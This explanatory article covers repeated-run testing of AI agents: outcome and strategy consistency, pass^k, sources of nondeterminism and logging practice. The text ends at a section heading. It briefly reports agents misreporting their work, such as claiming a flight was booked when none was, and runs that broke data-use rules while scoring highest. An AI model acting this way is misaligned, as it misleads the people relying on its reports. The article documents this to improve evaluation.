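# Repeated-run tests of AI agents: whether the strategy is stable and whether new information is used

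## What repeated runs of an AI agent can show

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and work on a task over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, operate office programs and answer customers' requests. An agent given the same task twice may take different steps and reach a different result. In a repeated-run test, a tester runs one agent on one task many times, records every step and compares the records. The comparison can show whether the agent succeeds reliably, whether it approaches the task the same way each time, and whether it uses what it observes. Most published scores cannot show any of this. Most researchers run the agent once per task and report the fraction of tasks it solved, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus noted in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

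### The parts of a test

One small office task for an AI agent is to find a time this week for a half-hour meeting between three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and book it. A language model on its own can only produce text. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the software that turns some of this text into actions. In this task, the actions are reading a calendar, sending a message or creating an event. The scaffold passes the result of each action back to the model, which then produces its next request. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit.

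An agent is a model and its scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word this way, and so do Bjarnason and colleagues, who tested agents on the 500 software repair problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of them with one scaffold and 34.9% with another, so a score for the model alone would mean little.

A run is one complete attempt at the task, started fresh with no memory of other runs. Its trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations, such as reading Ana's calendar, seeing its entries, and then reading Ben's. The history at a given decision is everything the agent has seen and done so far. When the run ends, a grader checks the result. A good grader checks the calendars and ignores the agent's closing message, because the message may not match what the agent did. In Anthropic's example, an agent may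 say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

In the meeting task, the three calendars have only two gaps in common, on Tuesday at 10:00 and on Thursday at 15:00. Thursday works in every run, but in about half of the runs, which the test software picks at random, Ben has a dentist's appointment on Tuesday morning that is missing from his calendar. A second program plays Ben and mentions the appointment if the agent asks about Tuesday.

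### One run, and the average of many

Suppose the agent books the meeting correctly in a single run. This result has probability 0.9 if the agent succeeds nine times in ten and 0.5 if it succeeds half the time, so it favours the higher success rate by a ratio of only 1.8 to 1. Ten successes in ten independent runs would favour it by about 357 to 1.

An agent's score can depend heavily on which run a tester reports. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real web applications, describes three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one staff-grievance task. The runs scored 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points, although the test software had reset the applications to the same starting state each time.

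Runs of the same task differ partly because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. A different draw early in the run can lead to a different action, which brings back a different observation, and the runs then diverge further. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of one task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. Testing on many tasks reduces the effect of this variation on the overall score but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on all 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

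Averaging over many runs removes most of the luck but leaves an ambiguity. In the terms of *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), each task has its own success probability, and the overall score estimates the average of these:

average success rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Take ten tasks. One agent has p = 1 on five of them and p = 0 on the rest; another has p = 0.5 on all ten. Both average 50%. Now ask for three correct runs in a row. The agent that always solves half the tasks manages this on five tasks out of ten. The agent that solves every task half the time manages it with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, on each task. (Researchers write pass^k for the probability that all k runs succeed.)

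*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for agents that succeed 60% of the time, and explains why the difference matters in practice. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, developers can find those tasks and either fix the agent or avoid using it for them. Failures that fall on different tasks from run to run are much harder to guard against.

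Real agents seem to lie between the two patterns. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a deployed system that searches product documentation to answer questions. They ran each of 739 questions ten times. The system retrieved the correct page in 61.5% of all runs. It did so at least once for 69.4% of the questions and every time for 50.9%, so the result varied between runs for 18.5%. If every question had the same 61.5% chance, fewer than 1% would have succeeded all ten times. Instead, the system consistently succeeded or consistently failed on most questions. Retrieving the correct page is only a proxy for answering correctly, since the system can give a right answer without that page or a wrong answer with it.

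*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that two runs of a web agent can have nearly identical success rates and still disagree on a meaningful fraction of the individual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was steadier in a test that Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe in *cua-speedrun*. Of 50 desktop tasks, it fully solved 42 in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none.

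### Three properties and four invented agents

Outcome consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of a task have the same result, whether success or failure. Strategy consistency is the degree to which they follow the same approach, whatever the result. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. All five runs earned full credit, but the agent didn't always use the same strategy. In one run, it entered formulas in successive rows, which took seven batches of actions. In another, it selected the whole column and filled it with one formula, which took two batches.

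Adaptability is how much and how fast new observations improve an agent's later decisions. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) uses a narrower notion, revising strategy after feedback within a single session. This excludes both agents that repeat a fixed policy and learning that takes effect only between sessions.

Four invented agents, each run ten times on the meeting task, show how these properties come apart.

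| Agent | What it does | Correct bookings | Steps across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Reads all three calendars and books the last common gap, Thursday | 10 of 10 | The same |
| Stuck | Reads only Ana's calendar, books Monday at 9:00, receives a warning that Ben is busy and leaves the booking in place | 0 of 10 | The same |
| Erratic | Reads the calendars in a changing order, sometimes skips one, sometimes messages Ben and ignores the reply | 6 of 10 | Different |
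| Responsive | Reads all three calendars and asks Ben about Tuesday; books Tuesday if Ben agrees and Thursday if Ben mentions the dentist | 10 of 10 | Different |

Counting successes separates the stuck and erratic agents from the other two, but does not distinguish the steady agent from the responsive one. Comparing steps groups the steady agent with the stuck one and the responsive agent with the erratic one, which misleads a tester who takes sameness as a mark of quality. The stuck agent is perfectly consistent in both outcome and strategy. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, warn of this case and conclude that a consistency score is meaningful only alongside a measure of competence.

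Unlike the erratic agent's trajectories, the responsive agent's show a link between an observation and the action after it. Every Tuesday booking follows a yes from Ben, and every Thursday booking follows his reply about the dentist. Formally establishing this link requires a test that changes only the observation and keeps the rest of the history fixed. One could also argue that the responsive agent has a single strategy, "ask Ben, then book accordingly", which produces two sequences of steps.

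The steady agent's plan works, so the ten runs don't show what it would do if the plan stopped working. If the tester filled Chloe's Thursday afternoon, the agent might switch to Tuesday or book Thursday anyway.

Repeated-run tests are hard to interpret because the same pattern can have different causes. Runs may differ because of noise or because the agent responded sensibly to different observations. Similar runs may mean that the agent is reliable, or that it continues with its plan even after the evidence has undercut it.

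There is good evidence that real agents show the second kind of sameness. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted the solution to a task where the agent could come across it. In many runs, the agent displayed the solution but didn't use it. In more than 96% of such cases on the software tasks, the agent's written reasoning never mentioned the solution. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues changed computer environments so that an assumption behind a previously successful run no longer held, though the task could still be solved. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Agents often encountered evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their approach.

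The evidence on variation is more ambiguous. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task. If that is right, some variation comes from greater ability, and a tester who penalised all variation would favour the weaker model.

### Separate runs and series of episodes

In separate runs, the tester wipes the agent's memory and resets the calendars before every attempt. In a series, the agent attempts the task, or variants of it, several times and may keep what it learned. Each attempt in a series is called an episode, and the whole series, which starts with no memory of any other series, is called a trial. Usage varies, and Anthropic calls a single run a trial. *EvoMemBench* (2026) describes an agent that carries experience between episodes in a memory, chooses each action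 based on that memory and the current episode's history, and updates the memory after feedback.

The same results can mean different things under the two designs. Suppose five attempts at the meeting task end in failure, failure, success, success, success. As separate runs, they suggest an agent that succeeds about 60% of the time, with poor outcome consistency. As five episodes of one trial, they may come from an agent that worked out after two failures that Ben's calendar is incomplete and has asked Ben in every episode since. A single trial is not enough to tell whether the agent learned this, because two failures and three successes in random order would have both failures first one time in ten.

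The remedy is to run several trials and add a control without memory. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did both. Its agents played 20 new text games with hidden rules, for five or ten episodes per game, in three independent trials. In the control condition, the agent lost its record of each episode before the next began. With full records of earlier episodes, Claude Opus 5 scored 11.4 points higher in the late episodes than in the early ones; in the control condition, it scored 5.1 points lower.

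A higher score in that study did not always mean more learning. When Li and colleagues compared models under the same scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0 against 51.1 for Qwen 3.8 Max, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly more, by 25.2 points against 23.0. Their logs also include a real example of the stuck agent. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, a GPT-5 Mini agent kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu, regardless of what the king had accepted or refused. A Kimi K3 agent instead used each refusal to decide which property of the food to test next.

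### Who needs the answers

A few runs are often too few to show whether a new model or a changed scaffold is an improvement. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of scaffold and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts late flights. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

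People who deploy agents must decide how much to let them do without a human check. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency that an agent must meet before it leaves its pilot phase. The required level depends on the job. For example, a brainstorming tool works poorly if it always gives the same ideas. Where the software around the agent changes often, adaptability probably matters as much as consistency.

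An auditor wants to know whether an organisation can account for what its agent does. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs and denies it in two, given the same request and policy. An auditor who read the record of only one run would find nothing wrong. Even when the results agree, compliance is harder to check if the agent's sequence of actions varies between runs, and the auditor has to decide whether a sample of runs is enough to approve the process.

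Safety evaluators look for rare, serious failures and must decide whether finding none in a test is a reason to release the agent. Average scores can mislead them. Ten of the 312 runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka broke the task's rules on data use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A small number of runs can also mislead evaluators, since an agent that does serious harm in 1% of its runs has about a 90% chance of completing ten runs without doing any.

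## Setting up the runs

A tester can attribute differences between runs to the agent only if everything else is held fixed, or at least any changes are recorded. *SpecPath* (2026), a study of coding agents, treats the model deployment, scaffold, prompts, tools, retry policy and budget as parts of one agent configuration, and compares results only within a configuration. By this definition, a tester who edits the prompt after the fifth of ten runs has five runs of each of two agents.

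### Fixing the agent and its limits

Runs that use the same model name may not use the same model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. A company can later point an alias at a different model, so a dated name is safer. OpenAI lists one for GPT-5.5 (gpt-5.5-2026-04-23) but lists GPT-6 Astra only as gpt-6-astra. If a model has no dated name, the tester should finish the runs within a short period and save the time of each request and any version identifier the service returns.

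The prompt includes any text the scaffold adds to the user's request. If the scaffold for the meeting task inserts today's date, Monday's and Wednesday's runs have different prompts, and "this week" leaves fewer free slots on Wednesday. Setting the test machine's clock to the same moment before every run removes this difference. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes a fixed set-up in which every model worked in one small scaffold with the same prompt, the same tools and a limit of 250 steps, and each task started from a stored snapshot of the code.

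Under a time limit, the same agent may do less work in one run than in another because the server or network is slower. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the limits on time and memory raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, by about 5 to 10 percentage points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that kept timing out. Slow responses from the model's server, retries and software downloads all used up the agent's time, and parallel runs shared the network connection. Limiting steps or tokens instead avoids this problem, with a generous time limit kept only to stop runs that hang.

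### Choosing the environment and clearing it between runs

In a deterministic environment, the same actions always produce the same observations. A seeded environment contains random events, but a starting number called the seed determines their outcomes, so the tester can repeat them. A live environment, such as the public web, changes on its own.

In the meeting task, a random seed determines whether Ben has a dentist's appointment on Tuesday. If the tester uses one seed for all ten runs, Ben is either always free or always busy, and the test covers only one of the two cases. If every run has a new seed, differences between runs can come from either the agent or Ben's schedule. A better design uses several seeds, repeats the run a few times with each, and gives every agent under comparison the same seeds. If a language model plays Ben, its replies will vary in wording even with the seed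 fixed, so the results are easier to interpret when Ben's replies are scripted.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend snapshots, stand-in tools or recorded outputs when tools depend on live data. Recordings cover only the requests that someone recorded, so the replay fails if the agent asks Ben about Friday and the recording holds only his answer about Tuesday. A live environment makes sense when the tester wants to know how the agent copes in real service. The tester should then save every observation and alternate the runs of the agents being compared, so that a change to a website affects them all.

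Separate runs also need a clean start, and a partial reset is easy to mistake for a full one. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), agents analysed biological data in cloud containers (isolated software environments). When the cloud service reused a container, it cleared only the working directory. Installed packages and temporary files remained, which could have shortened set-up for later runs. The researchers found no sign that any agent had read another run's results, but they hadn't logged which runs shared a container, so they couldn't trace the effect of reuse. They had also told the agents not to look up outside datasets but hadn't blocked internet access, so the agents could have broken the rule.

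In the meeting task, traces of an earlier run could remain in the calendars, Ana's sent messages, a notes file, the memory of the program that plays Ben, or any memory feature the model provider offers. Rebuilding everything from a stored image is more reliable than deleting the known traces.

### Why identical set-ups still give different runs

Sampling is the most familiar cause. At each step, a language model assigns a score z to every token it could produce next, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature T controls how strongly high scores dominate:

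probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … ]

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent choosing among four actions, each treated as a single token. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a person, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. The agent looks up the order with probability 63.7% at temperature 1, 86.9% at temperature 0.5 and 45.3% at temperature 2. If a run contained ten separate choices with these scores, the agent would choose the highest-scoring action all ten times in about 1% of runs at temperature 1 and about 25% at temperature 0.5.

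The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding). This removes the random draw, but the scores can still change from one run to the next.

The scores change because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. In a language model the differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which greedy decoding chose "know" in one run, where it led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and "have" in another, where "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

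On a shared server, the order of addition depends partly on other customers' requests, because the server processes several requests in a batch and its graphics processors split up sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and received 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

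Hardware and batch size can also affect results. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations with a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary with 32-bit numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that switching between two 16-bit formats was enough to change answers, and that one changed token typically altered much of what followed.

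### Caching on the model's server

An agent's scaffold resends the whole history to the model at every step. To save time, the server can reuse its intermediate calculations for the part it has already processed (prefix caching), but these can differ slightly from fresh ones. Patodiya measured the effects in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), using 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each. The tests used temperature 0, a fixed seed and one request at a time, which ruled out sampling and batching as causes.

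With prefix caching off, a second pass through the tasks matched the first pass token for token in all ten configurations. Turning caching on changed the trajectory of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 37.4% of tasks. That share rose to 82.5% when the model's weights were quantized, meaning stored in four bits each instead of 16 to save memory. When Patodiya ran the four-bit weights through the 16-bit calculation routines, the figure fell to 33.4%. The increase therefore came mainly from the serving software's arithmetic, so a tester should record the version of that software as well as the model file. At 16 bits, caching changed only 3.5% of answers to single mathematics questions. A likely reason is that one changed token in an agent's run can affect every later request.

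Those percentages compare caching on with caching off. For repeated runs, it is more useful to compare two passes with caching on. By default, llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own machine, also has a second cache that stores whole past conversations. With this second cache on, 31 of the 80 tasks (39%) went differently on the second pass of the four-bit model, compared with one task when it was off. The effect was smaller when Patodiya shuffled the tasks, at 20.0% to 28.7% over five random orders. Turning the second cache off added 5% to the average time per request.

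Patodiya argues that the server may cause some of the variation between runs that researchers usually attribute to the model when they measure an agent's reliability. The evidence comes from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics card, so the size of the effect on large hosted models is unknown. The effect on success is also unclear, because the models solved too few of the agent tasks. On the mathematics questions, caching turned 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

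### How much variation remains at temperature 0

Bjarnason and colleagues offer the best evidence on a realistic task. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, pairing each with two scaffolds and running each pair at temperature 0 and at the temperature recommended for the model. Ten runs of each of the twelve combinations produced 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, is a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained further for coding in R2E-Gym, one of the two scaffolds. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote the other scaffold, nano-agent, so none of the models had trained with it.

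| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
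| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The figure after each ± is the standard deviation of the ten single-run scores. If temperature 0 had made the agents deterministic, it would be zero in the last column. Instead, it was at least as large as at the recommended temperature for every pair. Single runs of Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. (How many runs a comparison needs depends on this spread.)

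Temperature 0 did delay the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, which is still near the start of a trajectory. In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B made two attempts at a task that required changing how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. The reasoning in both runs was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

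In this example, a small difference in wording came before a large difference in outcome, but one example can't establish how often that happens. Many early differences may be harmless changes of phrase. The study also doesn't establish how much of the variation at temperature 0 came from the model's server and how much from the tools.

### Temperature 0 or the deployed setting

The largest change in the table is in DeepSWE-preview's average score, which fell by 11 points with nano-agent and by 15 with R2E-Gym when the researchers set the temperature to 0. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Repetition may also have contributed, since Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself. A tester who chose temperature 0 to get a cleaner measurement would have measured a much weaker agent than the one its users run.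 Devstral-2 showed no significant change, so the size of the effect is hard to guess in advance.

The main test should use the temperature at which the agent is deployed, because most readers want to know how the agent will behave in use. A few additional runs at temperature 0 can show how much runs still vary when the model no longer draws tokens at random, which helps find faults in the server, the tools or the reset procedure. The difference in spread between the two settings does not measure how much variation comes from sampling, because the agent may take different paths at each setting.

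A tester who hosts the model can also keep the deployed temperature and reuse the same random seed. The agent then draws from its normal probabilities, and any difference between two runs with the same seed must come from something other than the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal warn that hosted services may promise only their best effort to honour a seed. Reusing a seed is also for diagnosis. The main test needs a different seed for each run, because ten runs with one seed provide little more evidence than a single run.

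Many reasoning models don't let testers choose the temperature. AWS's technical summary *Claude Fable 5* states that it must be 1.0 or unset. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user's error message shows that the service rejected a value of 0.1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the routing service ignores the setting for that model. This is harder to notice than a rejection, so a tester could report results "at temperature 0" that came from ordinary sampling. Another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none", but switching off reasoning would change the agent far more than the temperature does.

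### Recording why each run stopped

A run can end because of a fault outside the agent, such as a crash or a login error. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, excluded roughly 27% of runs because of such faults. It kept the runs that hit the time limit and graded the state in which the agent had left the task. Of these, 11.8% passed and would have been misgraded if every timeout had counted as a failure.

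*SpecPath* counts timeouts, empty answers and failed checks against the agent, but excludes runs where the model provider or the test software failed and reports how many were excluded. Other testers could adopt this rule. Suppose that in ten runs of the meeting task the agent books correctly seven times and wrongly once, and the provider fails twice. The success rate is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%, with two runs excluded. Counting the excluded runs as failures would give 70%. The 87.5% figure may still be too high, because long runs are more likely to hit an outage and may also be the harder ones.

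*Before They Can Solve* (2026) notes that shared model servers limit simultaneous requests and that requests over the limit can fail without an obvious error. The log therefore needs a separate field for infrastructure errors.

Complete logs also let a tester correct the grading later. Patodiya's first grading program accepted only one answer format and wrongly failed between 13% and 37% of the mathematics answers in one condition. Patodiya had saved the full text, so regrading required no new runs.

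A usable record contains the following:

- For the whole test: the exact model name and dates, the full prompt, the scaffold version, tool definitions, all limits, the sampling settings the service actually applied, and a copy of the starting state. For a self-hosted model, add the hardware, serving software, number format and cache settings.
- For each run: its position in the order, start time, seeds, container identifier and a check that the starting state matches the stored copy.
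- For each step: the complete text sent to the model, its raw output, the action and its arguments, the observation, any retry or error, the time taken, and the tokens used, including cached tokens if the server reports them.
- At the end: the final state of the environment, the grade, the total cost and the stopping reason. Useful categories are finished, step limit, token limit, time limit, provider error and test-software error.

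Several faults leave a recognisable pattern in these records:

| Sign | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions Ben's dentist before asking him | Memory from an earlier run | Search each trajectory for facts the agent has not yet observed |
| Later runs are faster or more successful | Leftover files, packages or server state | Shuffle the order and rebuild the environment before each run |
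| The same tool request returns different content | A changed website or database | Compare saved observations across runs |
| Results shift on one date across unrelated tasks | A silently updated model or service | Repeat a small fixed set of tasks at the start and end of the test |
| Failures cluster when many runs are active | Request limits or shared bandwidth | Repeat some of the failed runs one at a time |
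| Long runs match word for word at temperature 1 | A reused seed or stored responses | Change the seed and turn off response caching |

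## Measuring whether results repeat

After excluding runs that failed for outside reasons, a tester has m graded runs of each task, of which c succeeded. Researchers usually summarise these counts with pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. For larger k, pass@k can't be lower than that rate and pass^k can't be higher.

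Pass@k suits work in which someone can check several results and keep a good one, as when a programmer tests five patches and merges one that works. Pass^k is more suitable when every result takes effect, as with an agent that sends meeting invitations.

### Estimating both measures from the same runs

Cubing an agent's observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average. If an agent books the meeting correctly in 7 of 10 runs, this method gives 0.7³, or 0.343. An agent with a true success probability of 0.7 does have a pass^3 of 0.343, but the estimates from ten runs average 0.386, because lucky samples raise the cube by more than unlucky ones lower it.

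The standard estimate instead looks at every possible group of k runs among the m recorded ones. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Ten runs with seven successes and three failures contain 120 groups of three. In 35 of these groups every run succeeds, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. In only one group does every run fail, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.99. The method is unbiased because, if runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k runs in a given group succeed with probability p^k, and the fraction of groups that do so averages p^k. The method needs at least k runs, and with exactly k runs the estimate for a single task is either 0 or 1.

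For a set of tasks, the tester calculates the measure for each task and then averages across tasks. The two agents from earlier that both succeed 50% of the time have pass^3 values of 0.50 and 0.125. Cubing the overall success rate would give 0.125 for both and hide the difference. Their pass@3 values are 0.50 and 0.875, so the agent whose results vary scores lower on pass^3 but higher on pass@3.

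Pass^k also magnifies faults in the test. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of correct runs, a perfect agent's average success rate falls by only one point, but its pass^20 falls to 82%, because about 18% of tasks will have at least one wrongly failed run in 20.

### From τ-bench to current figures

Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests by following a policy and changing a database. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites the benchmark's best-known result, that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks but had a pass^8 of 25%. The paper labels the second figure pass@8, which can't be right because pass@8 is never lower than the single-run rate.

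*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test of the same kind, Thinkingbox, to run 18 models 20 times each on 507 business workflows. The tasks include changing hotel bookings, updating insurance claims and granting staff access to software. Every run starts from the same records, a language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the final records with the required ones.

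Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of its runs and GPT-5.4 passed 65.36%, a difference well within the margin of error. Despite these similar averages, Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 47.53% of the tasks, compared with 25.25% for GPT-5.4.

In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 tasks, failed all 20 on 45, and had mixed results on the other 334, about two thirds of the benchmark. Its pass@20, the share of tasks it passed at least once, was therefore 91.12%. Its successes were unevenly spread across tasks. If it had the same 65.36% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.02% of tasks, compared with the actual 25%.

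In another of Microsoft's comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had average success rates of 37.91% and 37.66%. Kimi-K2.6 solved 84.22% of tasks at least once and 3.16% every time, compared with 70.02% and 13.81% for Claude Opus 4.6. Li, Ko and colleagues put the average for Claude Opus 4.6 at 32.09%, so the two models may be less evenly matched than they appear here. The simulated customer's changing replies may also cause some of the variation in all these figures.

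*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter measure to easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires success across repeated runs and variants.

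That figure combines consistent errors with occasional ones. A model that always answers three variants correctly and always gets the fourth wrong fails the family, even though its result on each question never changes. Another model might fail the same family because it occasionally misses a question it usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* also defines an ordinary pass^4 for repeated runs of a single question, and only this version is comparable with the Thinkingbox results. The exam tests how models answer questions, so it isn't direct evidence about agents that work over many steps.

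*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests agents repeatedly on harder tasks. The agents buy experiments on a simulated system, such as two competing populations, and must write equations that predict its behaviour under new conditions. Each of four agents attempted every task three times. Ji and colleagues call these attempts episodes, but they are separate runs because the agents kept no memory between them. The table gives the number of tasks each agent solved in none, one, two or all three runs, and the measures that follow from those counts.

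| Agent | Tasks | Solved in 0, 1, 2, 3 runs | Average success | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 4, 3, 5, 8 | 62% | 40% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 6, 6, 1, 7 | 48% | 35% | 70% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 55, 9, 5, 11 | 22% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 58, 6, 6, 10 | 20% | 13% | 28% |

Total scores changed little between repeats. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved 18, 18 and 16 of the 80 tasks, but its result varied between runs on 14 tasks. For the two strongest agents, the result of one run on a task predicted the result of another moderately well. A further run succeeded in 34 of the 40 cases where the first run had solved the task, and in 12 of the 40 where it had failed.

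Not all of this variation came from the agents. Each repeat used fresh random noise in the measurements, so an agent that bought the same experiment in two repeats would see slightly different numbers. Ji and colleagues also ran out of credit partway through and moved 34 of the 80 further runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 from the providers' own services to OpenRouter.

### Why pass^k mixes skill with consistency

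An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 0.73. An agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 0.60, although its results are perfectly repeatable. The first agent scores higher because its average success rate is higher. To measure consistency, a tester therefore needs both pass^k and the average success rate, as in the comparison of Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.4.

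The same problem arises when tasks differ in length. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 50-step task 61% of the time. For all k runs of a task with T steps to succeed, the agent needs kT correct steps:

pass^k = 0.99^(kT)

Pass^3 is therefore 74% for the 10-step task and 22% for the 50-step one. The agent is equally reliable at every step in both tasks, but the longer task has more steps at which it can fail.

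Khanal and colleagues studied the effect of task length with ten open-weight models. They planned three runs of each model on each of 396 tasks with each of two scaffolds, and completed 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

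Khanal and colleagues propose plotting pass^k against task length, but their tables give the single-run success rate. For a given average rate, pass^3 can be anywhere between the cube of that average and the average itself. The range is 44% to 76% for the shortest tasks and 14% to 52% for the longest. Pass^3 very probably fell as tasks got longer, but the averages don't show by how much.

Human working time also predicted difficulty better for software tasks than for document processing. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, the average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while the average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long. Testers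 who study task length should therefore count the agent's steps as well.

Khanal and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that success falls faster with task length than it would if mistakes were independent, because one mistake makes the next more likely. They assume that tasks in the 30-minute to two-hour group are about four times as long as the shortest ones. If mistakes were independent, a model's success rate on these longer tasks would then be its rate on the shortest tasks raised to the fourth power. Only two of the ten models did worse than this prediction, and the other eight did better.

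### The outcome consistency score and its bias

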